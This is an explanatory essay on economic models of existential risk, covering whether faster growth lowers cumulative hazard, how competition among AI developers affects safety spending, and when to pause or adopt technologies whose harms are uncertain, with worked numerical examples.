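If technological growth stopped and left a constant positive hazard, catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

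How soon stagnation becomes dangerous depends on the hazard from existing technology. A commenter called riceissa, replying to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner's forum post announcing the first draft, argued that the hazard would drop sharply if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. In the same discussion, Trammell guessed that most of today's hazard comes from things like existing nuclear stockpiles. As an illustration, he supposed that halting growth would reduce the hazard from 1% a century to 0.8%. At that lower rate, a halted world would take 1,750 years to accumulate the total hazard of 0.14 in the three-stage example. Catastrophe becomes almost certain at any constant positive hazard if stagnation lasts long enough, but a pause of a few decades at 0.8% a century would add very little risk.

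### How wealth could buy safety

The integral gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. To supply one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, by banning risky production or paying for things like disease monitoring. If x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep, then

C = A · x and δ = constant × A^α · x^β

Technology by itself always raises the hazard, since α is positive. The model also assumes that β is larger than α, so society can reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety. If β were no larger than α, society could prevent a catastrophe only by giving up consumption altogether. The 2024 version therefore still depends on a condition much like the "moderate parameters", but the condition is now an assumption of the model instead of a phrase in the abstract. An appendix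 replaces the formula with a much broader class of hazard functions and gets the same result about acceleration.

At first people are poor and the planner gives up nothing, so the hazard rises with technology. Once safety becomes worth buying, the planner balances the utility of 1% more consumption against the harm from the extra risk it brings:

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V, so δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV)

Here V is the value of humanity's whole future. What happens next depends on γ:

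- If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V levels off while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking. The hazard falls exponentially and its total is finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1 and V grows in a straight line, so the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. That is too slow, because the sum of 1/t has no limit.
- If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and V grow at the same rate and the hazard settles at a positive constant.

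Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1, but a γ just above 1 doesn't guarantee safety. With the inputs from the paper's illustration, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year if γ is 1.5, but by only 0.01% a year if γ is 1.01. Survival also requires fast enough growth. If γ is 1.5, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time, as it does under exponential growth.

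Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Chetty among the evidence for values of γ above 1, but Chetty's average was 0.71. With that value and the illustration's other inputs, the hazard settles at about 0.29% a year, nearly three times its present level, and humanity can expect to last about 345 years. If technology stopped at today's level, the hazard would stay at 0.1% and humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy when γ is below 1. The formal result still holds in that case, but it is only a weak argument for speed, because the chance of surviving for ever is zero at any speed.

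The illustration uses a γ of 1.5, 2% growth, a 2% discount rate and a current hazard of 0.1% a year, a figure from the Stern Review of climate economics. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the probability of survival is about 65%. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points. The leap essentially removes ten years of today's hazard from the total, so if today's hazard were ten times smaller and the rest of the future were the same, the gain would be about ten times smaller too.

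Policy can also add to the benefit of acceleration, because a planner who expects faster growth values the future more and so has reason to spend more on protecting it now. Greater patience has a similar effect. Late in the illustration, lowering the discount rate by 1% (from 2% to 1.98%) reduces the hazard more than raising the level of technology by 1%, unless γ is above 3.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

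The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study catastrophes that destroy a fixed proportion of consumption. In their framework, people don't become willing to pay a larger share of their consumption for safety as they get richer. Suppose there is a 1% chance of permanently losing half of consumption. With γ at 2, both rich and poor people would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove that chance, because the loss and the payment are both proportional to consumption.

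Richer people, however, would give up a larger share of their consumption to remove a 1% chance of extinction. Under the standard utility formula with γ = 2 and v = 6, people at today's American consumption level would give up 5.7%, and people twice as rich would give up 11.5%. The share rises because life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. This doesn't apply to a catastrophe that halves everyone's income but leaves them alive.

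The expected fall in risk therefore depends on the kind of catastrophe people are trying to prevent. If the most likely AI disaster would wreck the economy but leave most people alive, growth would give people much less reason to raise the share of income they spend on preventing it.

### Who buys the safety, and can they?

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will give way to low risk. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an online summary of his argument, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best case for the idea but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk. He argues that the growth of technology plausibly drives the worst risks, and that people can't remove those risks just by consuming less.

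Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the 2024 model survives this criticism because its hazard rises with technology directly. This answers the criticism only partly, because the formula still contains x^β, so giving up enough consumption reduces the danger from any technology to almost nothing. If knowledge itself creates a hazard of 0.01% a year that no spending can remove, cumulative risk is infinite at every γ, and humanity has at most an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years. The integral result still holds because it doesn't depend on anyone buying safety, but humanity can hope to survive indefinitely only if there is no such minimum hazard.

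Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in a comment quoted in the forum discussion that the 2020 version assumes a single planner sets policy for the whole world, which he called "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He pointed out that such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals and would have prepared properly for pandemics. Real countries, even rich ones, pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

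Trammell agreed that the world spends too little on safety, but thought this was due more to neglect of future generations than to rivalry between countries. Trammell guessed that if the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, it would be willing to pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce existential risk, and that full concern for the future would increase the amount by a much larger factor. Shulman replied that caring about the long run also raises the stakes of a race, since each side then wants control of the future.

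Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede part of this in their 2024 paper, writing that bad policy could reduce or even overturn the benefit of acceleration, though only if the failure were severe and lasting. Their own appendix suggests that the failure may be severe. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk by about a twentieth. From this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would be at least 87, compared with 2 in their illustration. If β were 87 in the illustration, the planner would already be giving up about 3% of consumption for safety. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that explicit spending on reducing existential risk was around $100 million in 2020, or about 0.0001% of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates safety effort in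 their broader sense, but actual effort would have to be more than 20,000 times as large to match the planner's.

### When acceleration adds to the risk

The integral result also fails if something other than technology reduces the hazard over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which the hazard is A times x, and x now falls over time as (1 + t)^(−2), perhaps because institutions improve at their own pace. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its total is finite only if k is below 1. Speeding technology up from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 therefore reduces the probability of surviving indefinitely to zero.

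The three-stage example shows how fast this independent progress has to be. Suppose that better institutions steadily reduce all the hazards, whatever the level of technology:

| Time for institutions to halve every hazard | Cumulative risk, 20 years a stage | Cumulative risk, 10 years a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 20 years | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| 10 years | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 5 years | 0.009 | 0.013 |

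Faster technological growth lowers the total risk of catastrophe if institutions take more than about 12 years to halve the hazards, and raises it if they take less time, because waiting helps only when safety improves quickly in the meantime.

Acceleration can also bring dangerous technologies sooner without bringing protective ones sooner. Researchers might learn to engineer pathogens earlier, for instance, while vaccines arrive no earlier. If the middle stage in the example begins at year 10 instead of year 20, but the protective technology that ends it still arrives at year 40, cumulative risk rises from 0.14 to 0.18.

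Some people think that general progress in computing is selective in this way. riceissa cited an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If so, growth would speed up the danger more than the protection. riceissa also cited the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give people more time to deal with the risk. Another commenter, Alex HT, responded to Dai's argument by saying that safety depends on how much effort a society puts into it, so more time doesn't necessarily help a poor and reckless society.

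Gan includes both sides of that exchange in a model of an AI lab. Slower development means more months of state risk at each level of capability, but safety research done in the meantime makes every later model safer. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance falls to 8% if the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same development path, even when that research is only just productive enough for the plan to stay within set limits on risk and delay. These numbers come from forecasters' judgments, so they are also illustrative. A pause without safety research does much worse in the model, because the state risk continues while the lab learns nothing.

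### The speed that minimises risk

With transition risk, the yearly hazard depends on the speed of progress. Training an AI with unknown properties is an example, if the danger comes only at the moment of the experiment and the survivors are safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard and halves the time spent at risk, so cumulative risk stays the same. Jones's one-time gamble makes this assumption, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means disaster. Drawing faster brings out a black ball sooner but doesn't add more to the urn. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers cumulative transition risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Values above 1 are plausible if a society running many experiments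 at once has less chance to notice mistakes.

We can add a transition risk of this kind to the three-stage example. Let r be the number of stages completed per year, and let the yearly transition hazard be 0.1 × r², so that ζ is 2. Getting through three stages takes 3/r years, and cumulative risk is

X = 0.007/r + 0.3r

| Years per stage | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
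|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.015 | 0.155 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 6.5 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 26% |

The total risk is lowest at about 0.15 stages a year, or 6.5 years a stage. Speeding up from 20 years a stage to 10 therefore reduces the risk, while speeding up from 5 years to 2 increases it. If society can vary its speed, it is safest to move fastest where the state risk is highest, spending about 4.5 years on the middle stage and 10 on the early and late ones, which reduces the total risk to 0.085.

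Safety policy can make speed less dangerous than this example suggests. When progress is faster, each dollar spent on safety prevents more risk, so the planner spends more. In the 2024 model, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 2, that limit is 5 if γ is 1.5 but only 2 if γ is 3. So although long-run survival needs γ to be above 1, a very high γ makes acceleration more likely to be harmful. This part of the model relies on each safety measure covering many experiments at once, as a system for detecting pandemics in wastewater would. It doesn't fit protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their model "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

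Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main claim in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) is that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth gives people both more consumption and a better chance of survival. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage explaining that transition risk may put an upper limit on the safest speed, but that this speed is above zero as long as existing technology carries any state risk.

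The new claim is more robust than the one about moderate parameters, but less useful for deciding what to do. In the example, the safest speed is positive however large the transition risk is. But the safest pace is about 2 years per stage if the transition hazard is ten times smaller, and about 21 years per stage if it is ten times larger. No one has measured either kind of risk well enough to tell which pace is closer to the safest one for AI.

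2PM's conclusion from the paper, that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk, is true only when growth is below the risk-minimising rate. In the example, a society completing a stage every 2 years could cut its chance of catastrophe from 15% to 9% by slowing to one every 6.5 years.

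## Does competition between AI developers always raise the risk?

Carl Shulman's objection to the single planner applies to nearly all the models covered so far. Race models replace the planner with several companies or governments trying to stay ahead of one another. Each divides its resources between speed and safety. It hurries more than a planner would because it bears only part of the harm if its AI causes a catastrophe, and because it counts winning as a gain, although much of that gain comes at the expense of whoever would otherwise have won.

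Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much difference this could make. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Ending the contest for the prize would by itself achieve over 90% of that reduction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the total reduction would be smaller, and ending the contest would achieve 69% of it. These figures use the same forecasters' scenario as Gan's single-lab model and also depend on safety research progressing fast enough to make the extra months worthwhile.

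Even if racing is more dangerous than a binding agreement, it doesn't follow that each additional competitor makes it more dangerous still.

### Splitting a pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If it puts more into safety, its AGI is less likely to cause "doom" but arrives later, so the firm is less likely to be first. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, which raises the chance of doom once AGI arrives.

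When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom changes sign at the critical number.

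A small example with invented numbers shows how a single mechanism can produce all these results. Suppose a firm with resources R puts a share q of them into speed. It then reaches AGI at a rate of Rq a year, and its AGI causes doom with probability q. A safe winner gets a prize of 1, the losers get nothing, and doom costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future at 10% a year. If U is what the race is worth to each firm while it continues, the best choice of q satisfies

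1 − 4q = U

The left side is what a little extra speed adds to the firm's expected gain from arriving first, after allowing for the safety it gives up. The right side is what the firm loses by ending the race sooner. A firm with good prospects has more to lose from haste, so it buys more safety. An extra competitor reduces everyone's chance of the prize but not their loss from doom, so U falls and q rises. The chance of doom once AGI arrives is:

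| Firms | Total resources of 1, split equally | Resources of 0.2 each | Resources of 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 20.7% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| 6 | 27.9% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

With three firms, each has a 25% chance of winning safely and faces a 25% chance of doom, so the race is worth exactly zero to each of them. Extra resources bring the outcome closer, so firms discount it less. With one or two firms, the race has positive value and extra resources increase it, so firms become more careful. With four or more, the value is negative and falls further, so they become less careful.

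A firm wouldn't benefit from leaving the race. If four firms have resources of 0.2 each, the race is worth −0.05 to each of them. A firm that dropped out would get −0.15, because the other three would still race and it could no longer win.

The effect of more resources changes sign at a critical number of firms, but its size differs greatly on either side. Multiplying resources by ten cuts the chance of doom by nine percentage points when there is one firm and raises it by only one point when there are six. The critical number depends on how bad doom is for a firm. If a firm's loss from doom is L times the prize, the critical number is 2 + 1/L, which is 12 if L is 0.1 and 2.1 if L is 10. So whether more computing power would make three labs safer or more reckless depends on L, which nobody has measured.

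### More firms and richer firms in other models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an earlier race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team gets 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if it wins without one, and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

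Adding teams usually raises the risk in this model. If capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because if it were more careful, the second team could cut corners and overtake it. More teams tend to mean a smaller lead. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But an extra team can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing. If e is 0.1, a third team lowers the risk from 39% to 38%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and needs fewer shortcuts.

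Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, each may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. The players in this earlier model all die if their unsafe activity crosses an unknown threshold. The danger arises only with at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can distort the timing of deployment in either direction. Firms may deploy too early because they want a first-mover advantage, or stay out to learn from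 their rivals' experiments. In most models, more firms mean more risk, but that result isn't robust to changes in model structure.

The effect of resources is even less settled. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, doubling every team's capability doubles μ and widens the gaps between teams, while cutting safety gives a team no more of a head start than before. The risk therefore falls or stays at zero, and there is no critical number of teams. The direction of the effect depends on whether extra resources widen the gaps between rivals, as they do here, or bring forward an outcome that the firms may fear.

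### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

We might expect competitors to hold back if the potential disaster is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that they won't. Two players each hold an option to deploy AGI, and their payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Catastrophe costs each player D whether it leads or follows, so D cancels out of the comparison and doesn't affect when the race ends. The race ends once the value of AGI, V, reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the leader's cost of deploying, S is the follower's share, and π is the chance that AGI is safe.

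If π is 0.8, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing, that threshold is 12.5. But when the risk of catastrophe is included, deployment is worthwhile only if V is at least 37.5 when D is 100, or 262.5 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

This result assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Tan relaxes the assumption of equal risk, and D then matters again. With D at 100, a player who thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance will deploy at any positive V. A player who gives its own AGI 70% and its rival's 80% will wait until V reaches about 29. A worse catastrophe therefore makes players deploy sooner if they trust their own AGI more than their rival's, and later if they trust it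 less.

Restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can respond to each other. A revised version of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time, with each able to see what the other does. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at speed g, where a firm's top speed is 1. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard λ is constant above the threshold, the outcomes are:

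| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Pacing means moving no faster than the threshold. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms find the extra profit growth from racing together worth the danger. When it is above the upper cutoff, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. A higher hazard therefore favours restraint, as do faster safety progress and greater patience. Unlike in Tan's model, holding back can improve safety here, because a leader who slows removes some of the danger and its rival may slow too.

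In the middle range, a firm can't bring about pacing alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which competitors also slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

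### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* is best known for the claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, the model's rules give these chances of disaster:

| Inputs | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
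| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would win the race. But going from private to public knowledge can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. When μ and e are both 1, the leader can reduce the risk to 10% if its publicly known lead is 0.9, but only to 90% if the lead is 0.1.

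Knowing whether a rival has slowed down, as distinct from knowing how capable it is, makes agreements possible. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it where rivals can see it. At intermediate hazards, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough, since a firm could otherwise build a lasting lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could track progress inside the firms.

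An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, an increase to intermediate speeds can tempt a firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. This rules out an outcome where both stop early, which becomes possible again when news travels faster still.

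Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI. Near the end, monitoring could show a lagging country that it is about to lose and prompt it to deploy an unsafe system. The effect of information on risk therefore depends on what the rivals learn and whether they still have time to respond.

### Mergers, public projects and shared prizes

If competition makes firms hurry, merging them should reduce the risk. In the example with a total pool of 1, merging two firms into one reduces the chance of doom from 22% to 14.5%. That is still higher than everyone else would want. If doom harmed the world ten times as much as it harmed the firm, a planner would choose a chance of about 4%.

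Fudenberg and Koh's two models have different implications for mergers. In *Racing to Ruin*, competing firms never stop before the point where Fudenberg and Koh say a monopolist would. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a monopolist would race at any hazard below (1 − g)α, because no rival would erode its profits. Two firms may pace at some of those hazards, since each knows that if it raced, the other would too. The difference comes from whether a firm that has stopped can start again. If it can, the threat of a renewed race helps to keep both pacing.

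UChicago Harris reports that a government project designed for safety could improve outcomes and encourage private firms to be more careful. We can add such a project to the three-firm example, giving it the same resources as each firm (0.2) but putting only 5% of them into speed. The overall chance of doom falls from 25% to about 24%, even if the private firms gain nothing from the project's success. If each firm would get half the prize when the project wins safely, the firms slow down a little and the chance falls to 23%. The effect is small because such a slow project rarely wins. A faster project could backfire in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when teams know each other's capabilities, because a strong government team close behind the leader would force the leader to cut safety.

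The models agree more that narrowing the gap between winning and losing lowers the risk. Halving enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when capabilities are public and μ is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a similar model to study a promise by AI firms to share extraordinary profits. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the incentive to deploy first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. With one set of inputs from *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop at a technology level of 1.0 if they always split the market evenly, and between 1.9 and 3.5 if the more advanced firm gets a larger share.

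## Is it right to wait when the dangers are unknown?

Even a planner with no rivals has to decide when to start using a technology whose dangers nobody has measured. In Jones's models, the planner knows the hazard and never learns more about it. Real societies can learn, and the case for waiting depends on how they do so. They have a reason to wait if the dangers become clearer over time, but they learn nothing by waiting if the dangers can be discovered only through use. Economists have modelled both cases and reached opposite recommendations.

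### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not be harmful. If it is, a disaster reveals the harm at a random date that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. Some of the sectors using the new technology then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is harmful. In their example, that chance starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

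If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Q − 1 > μλη · [1/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q/(ρ − g_N)]

Q is the new technology's output relative to the old one's, and d is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of the new technology's output. μ is the chance that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The new and old technologies improve at rates g_N and g_O, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

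This planner is cautious, despite being risk-neutral, because some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology (η > 0). If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the potential damage is large. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so being stuck with a harmful technology is worse when it improves faster. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage is equivalent to 71 years of damage at its present level if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and to 500 years if it improves by 3.8%. In their example, where damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for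 the faster one.

But 3.8% is very close to the discount rate. Reworking the example with slightly higher discount rates reverses the order:

| Discount rate | Last sector switches, 2.6% growth | Last sector switches, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| 5% | Year 36 | Year 32 |
| 6% | Year 31 | Year 24 |

The theorem still holds, because it covers only the period after a certain date. With a 5% discount rate, every sector has already adopted the faster technology by then. Even at 4%, the faster technology spreads more widely for about the first 22 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster improvement should speed up adoption if damage is smaller than the technology's output. Gradual adoption is therefore a much firmer result than the paradox about growth.

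Firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early. In one of the paper's examples, each firm counts the square root of the true damage multiple, so firms in a sector that would do damage worth four times its output act as though it would do damage worth twice its output. With a 4% discount rate, the last sector switches in year 31 instead of 43, or in year 40 instead of 59. A uniform tax can slow every sector down but can't change which sectors go first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which keeps the most dangerous sectors waiting while the others choose freely.

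### If use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only where people use AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Gans contrasts this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", which requires only time.

A numerical example shows how much turns on this. Suppose there are two periods, and the second counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Full use of AI is worth 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. Without any learning, the planner should use AI if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. With learning, the best share of use in the first period is:

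| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Use reveals harm, reversible | Use reveals harm, irreversible | Time reveals harm, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, if the AI is harmful, waiting one period has a 50% chance of revealing it. If the planner learns about harm simply as time passes, and adoption is reversible, the best first-period choice is the same as with no learning, because using AI now doesn't change what the planner will know later or be able to do about it.

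At 27%, AI is a bad bet judged on the first period alone. It is still worth using because the planner then learns whether to continue, though if adoption is irreversible, it is worth using only on a smaller scale. At 20%, AI is a good bet, and a planner who couldn't learn would adopt it everywhere. A planner who can learn is more careful if adoption is irreversible, whichever way the learning happens. So the chance to learn can speed up adoption or slow it down, depending on how harm is discovered, whether people can stop using AI, and how worried the planner was to begin with.

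(The table comes from the payoffs in the January 2024 manuscript. Its printed threshold for reversible adoption has a minus sign where those payoffs give a plus. With the numbers above, that would put the highest acceptable chance of harm at 61% instead of 39%. Its upper threshold for irreversible adoption is also a little too high, at 33% instead of 29%.)

### Which kind of learning applies to AI?

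Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that it may be impossible to withdraw language models from secondary schools, even if they turn out to harm students' learning. Gans points out that an early study might find that AI makes assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the personalised teaching that develops later. Both could be right, in which case using the models in schools would be the best way to learn about the harm but also the hardest thing to undo, as in the irreversible column of the table.

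Gans expects testing before release to work when a product behaves the same way in a laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works less well when a product's effects depend on how millions of people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

For AI systems already in use, researchers could count how many of the known harms had shown up in testing before release, and how many emerged only because of wide deployment. They could also record how often users or governments managed to withdraw a system after discovering harm. A high rate of detection before release would support waiting, and a high rate of successful withdrawals would support trying systems out.

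People can learn from use that a chatbot spreads misinformation and then restrict it, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. So Gans's argument applies to existential risk only if smaller failures come first and resemble the large one. Gans mostly has lesser harms in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman get their 20% by doubling a survey's estimate of extinction risk to allow for other misuses, but the damage in their example is a few times a sector's output, which is far less than extinction.

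*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, summarises Gans as arguing that "the case for a pause is a case for learning" during the pause.

### What a month of waiting is worth

Gan turns that idea into a break-even condition for safety research in a single lab. Suppose a lab stops developing new models for a while, does safety research, and then continues exactly as it would have done. The pause lowers the total risk if

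m · A > w

where m is roughly the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present model running. In Gan's scenario of a lab heading for superhuman AI, A is 1.386 at the start and w is only 0.00235. A pause is therefore worthwhile at that point if research removes more than about 0.17% of later hazard per month. At Gan's fitted rate of learning, a month of research removes 8.3%, about 50 times as much, so the direction would survive a very large error.

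The case for pausing weakens later in development, because w rises and A shrinks as models become more dangerous. By month 15.9 of an 18-month development path, even the fitted rate of learning is too slow to justify a pause at the usual level of safety research. The condition for pausing also counts only risk, so it leaves out what people lose by getting the benefits later.

If research achieves nothing, m is zero and waiting only adds exposure. A permanent cap on the computing power for capability research also adds exposure, and one such cap raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario. But if the lab's computing power keeps growing during an early pause, the lab passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster afterwards. A year-long pause at the start then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, even if research achieves nothing during it. This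 result assumes that fast progress is no more dangerous per step than slow progress.

Gan also finds that pausing later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and old safety knowledge goes out of date. If research is three times as productive by the end and half of all knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.2. Starting then is only slightly better than pausing immediately, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

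### Houlden's pauses

Tom Houlden measures the effect on welfare as well as risk. He first adds 2% growth without AI to Jones's on-off model and spreads the risk over the years of use. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% hazard and γ at 1.01, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Under logarithmic utility, the new stopping rule works out as

v + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

where g₀ is growth without AI. With these growth rates and this hazard, the right side is 8. A planner with a 5% discount rate stops when v reaches 7.6, after 16 years. At 2% the planner stops after 10 years, and at 1% the AI stays off. The discount rate had no effect at all in Jones's version, and here it can decide the matter.

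Houlden then considers a six-month pause before deploying an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly hazard. The economy grows at 2% during the pause, and safety work cuts the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The reported effect on welfare ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. Pausing helps only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%.

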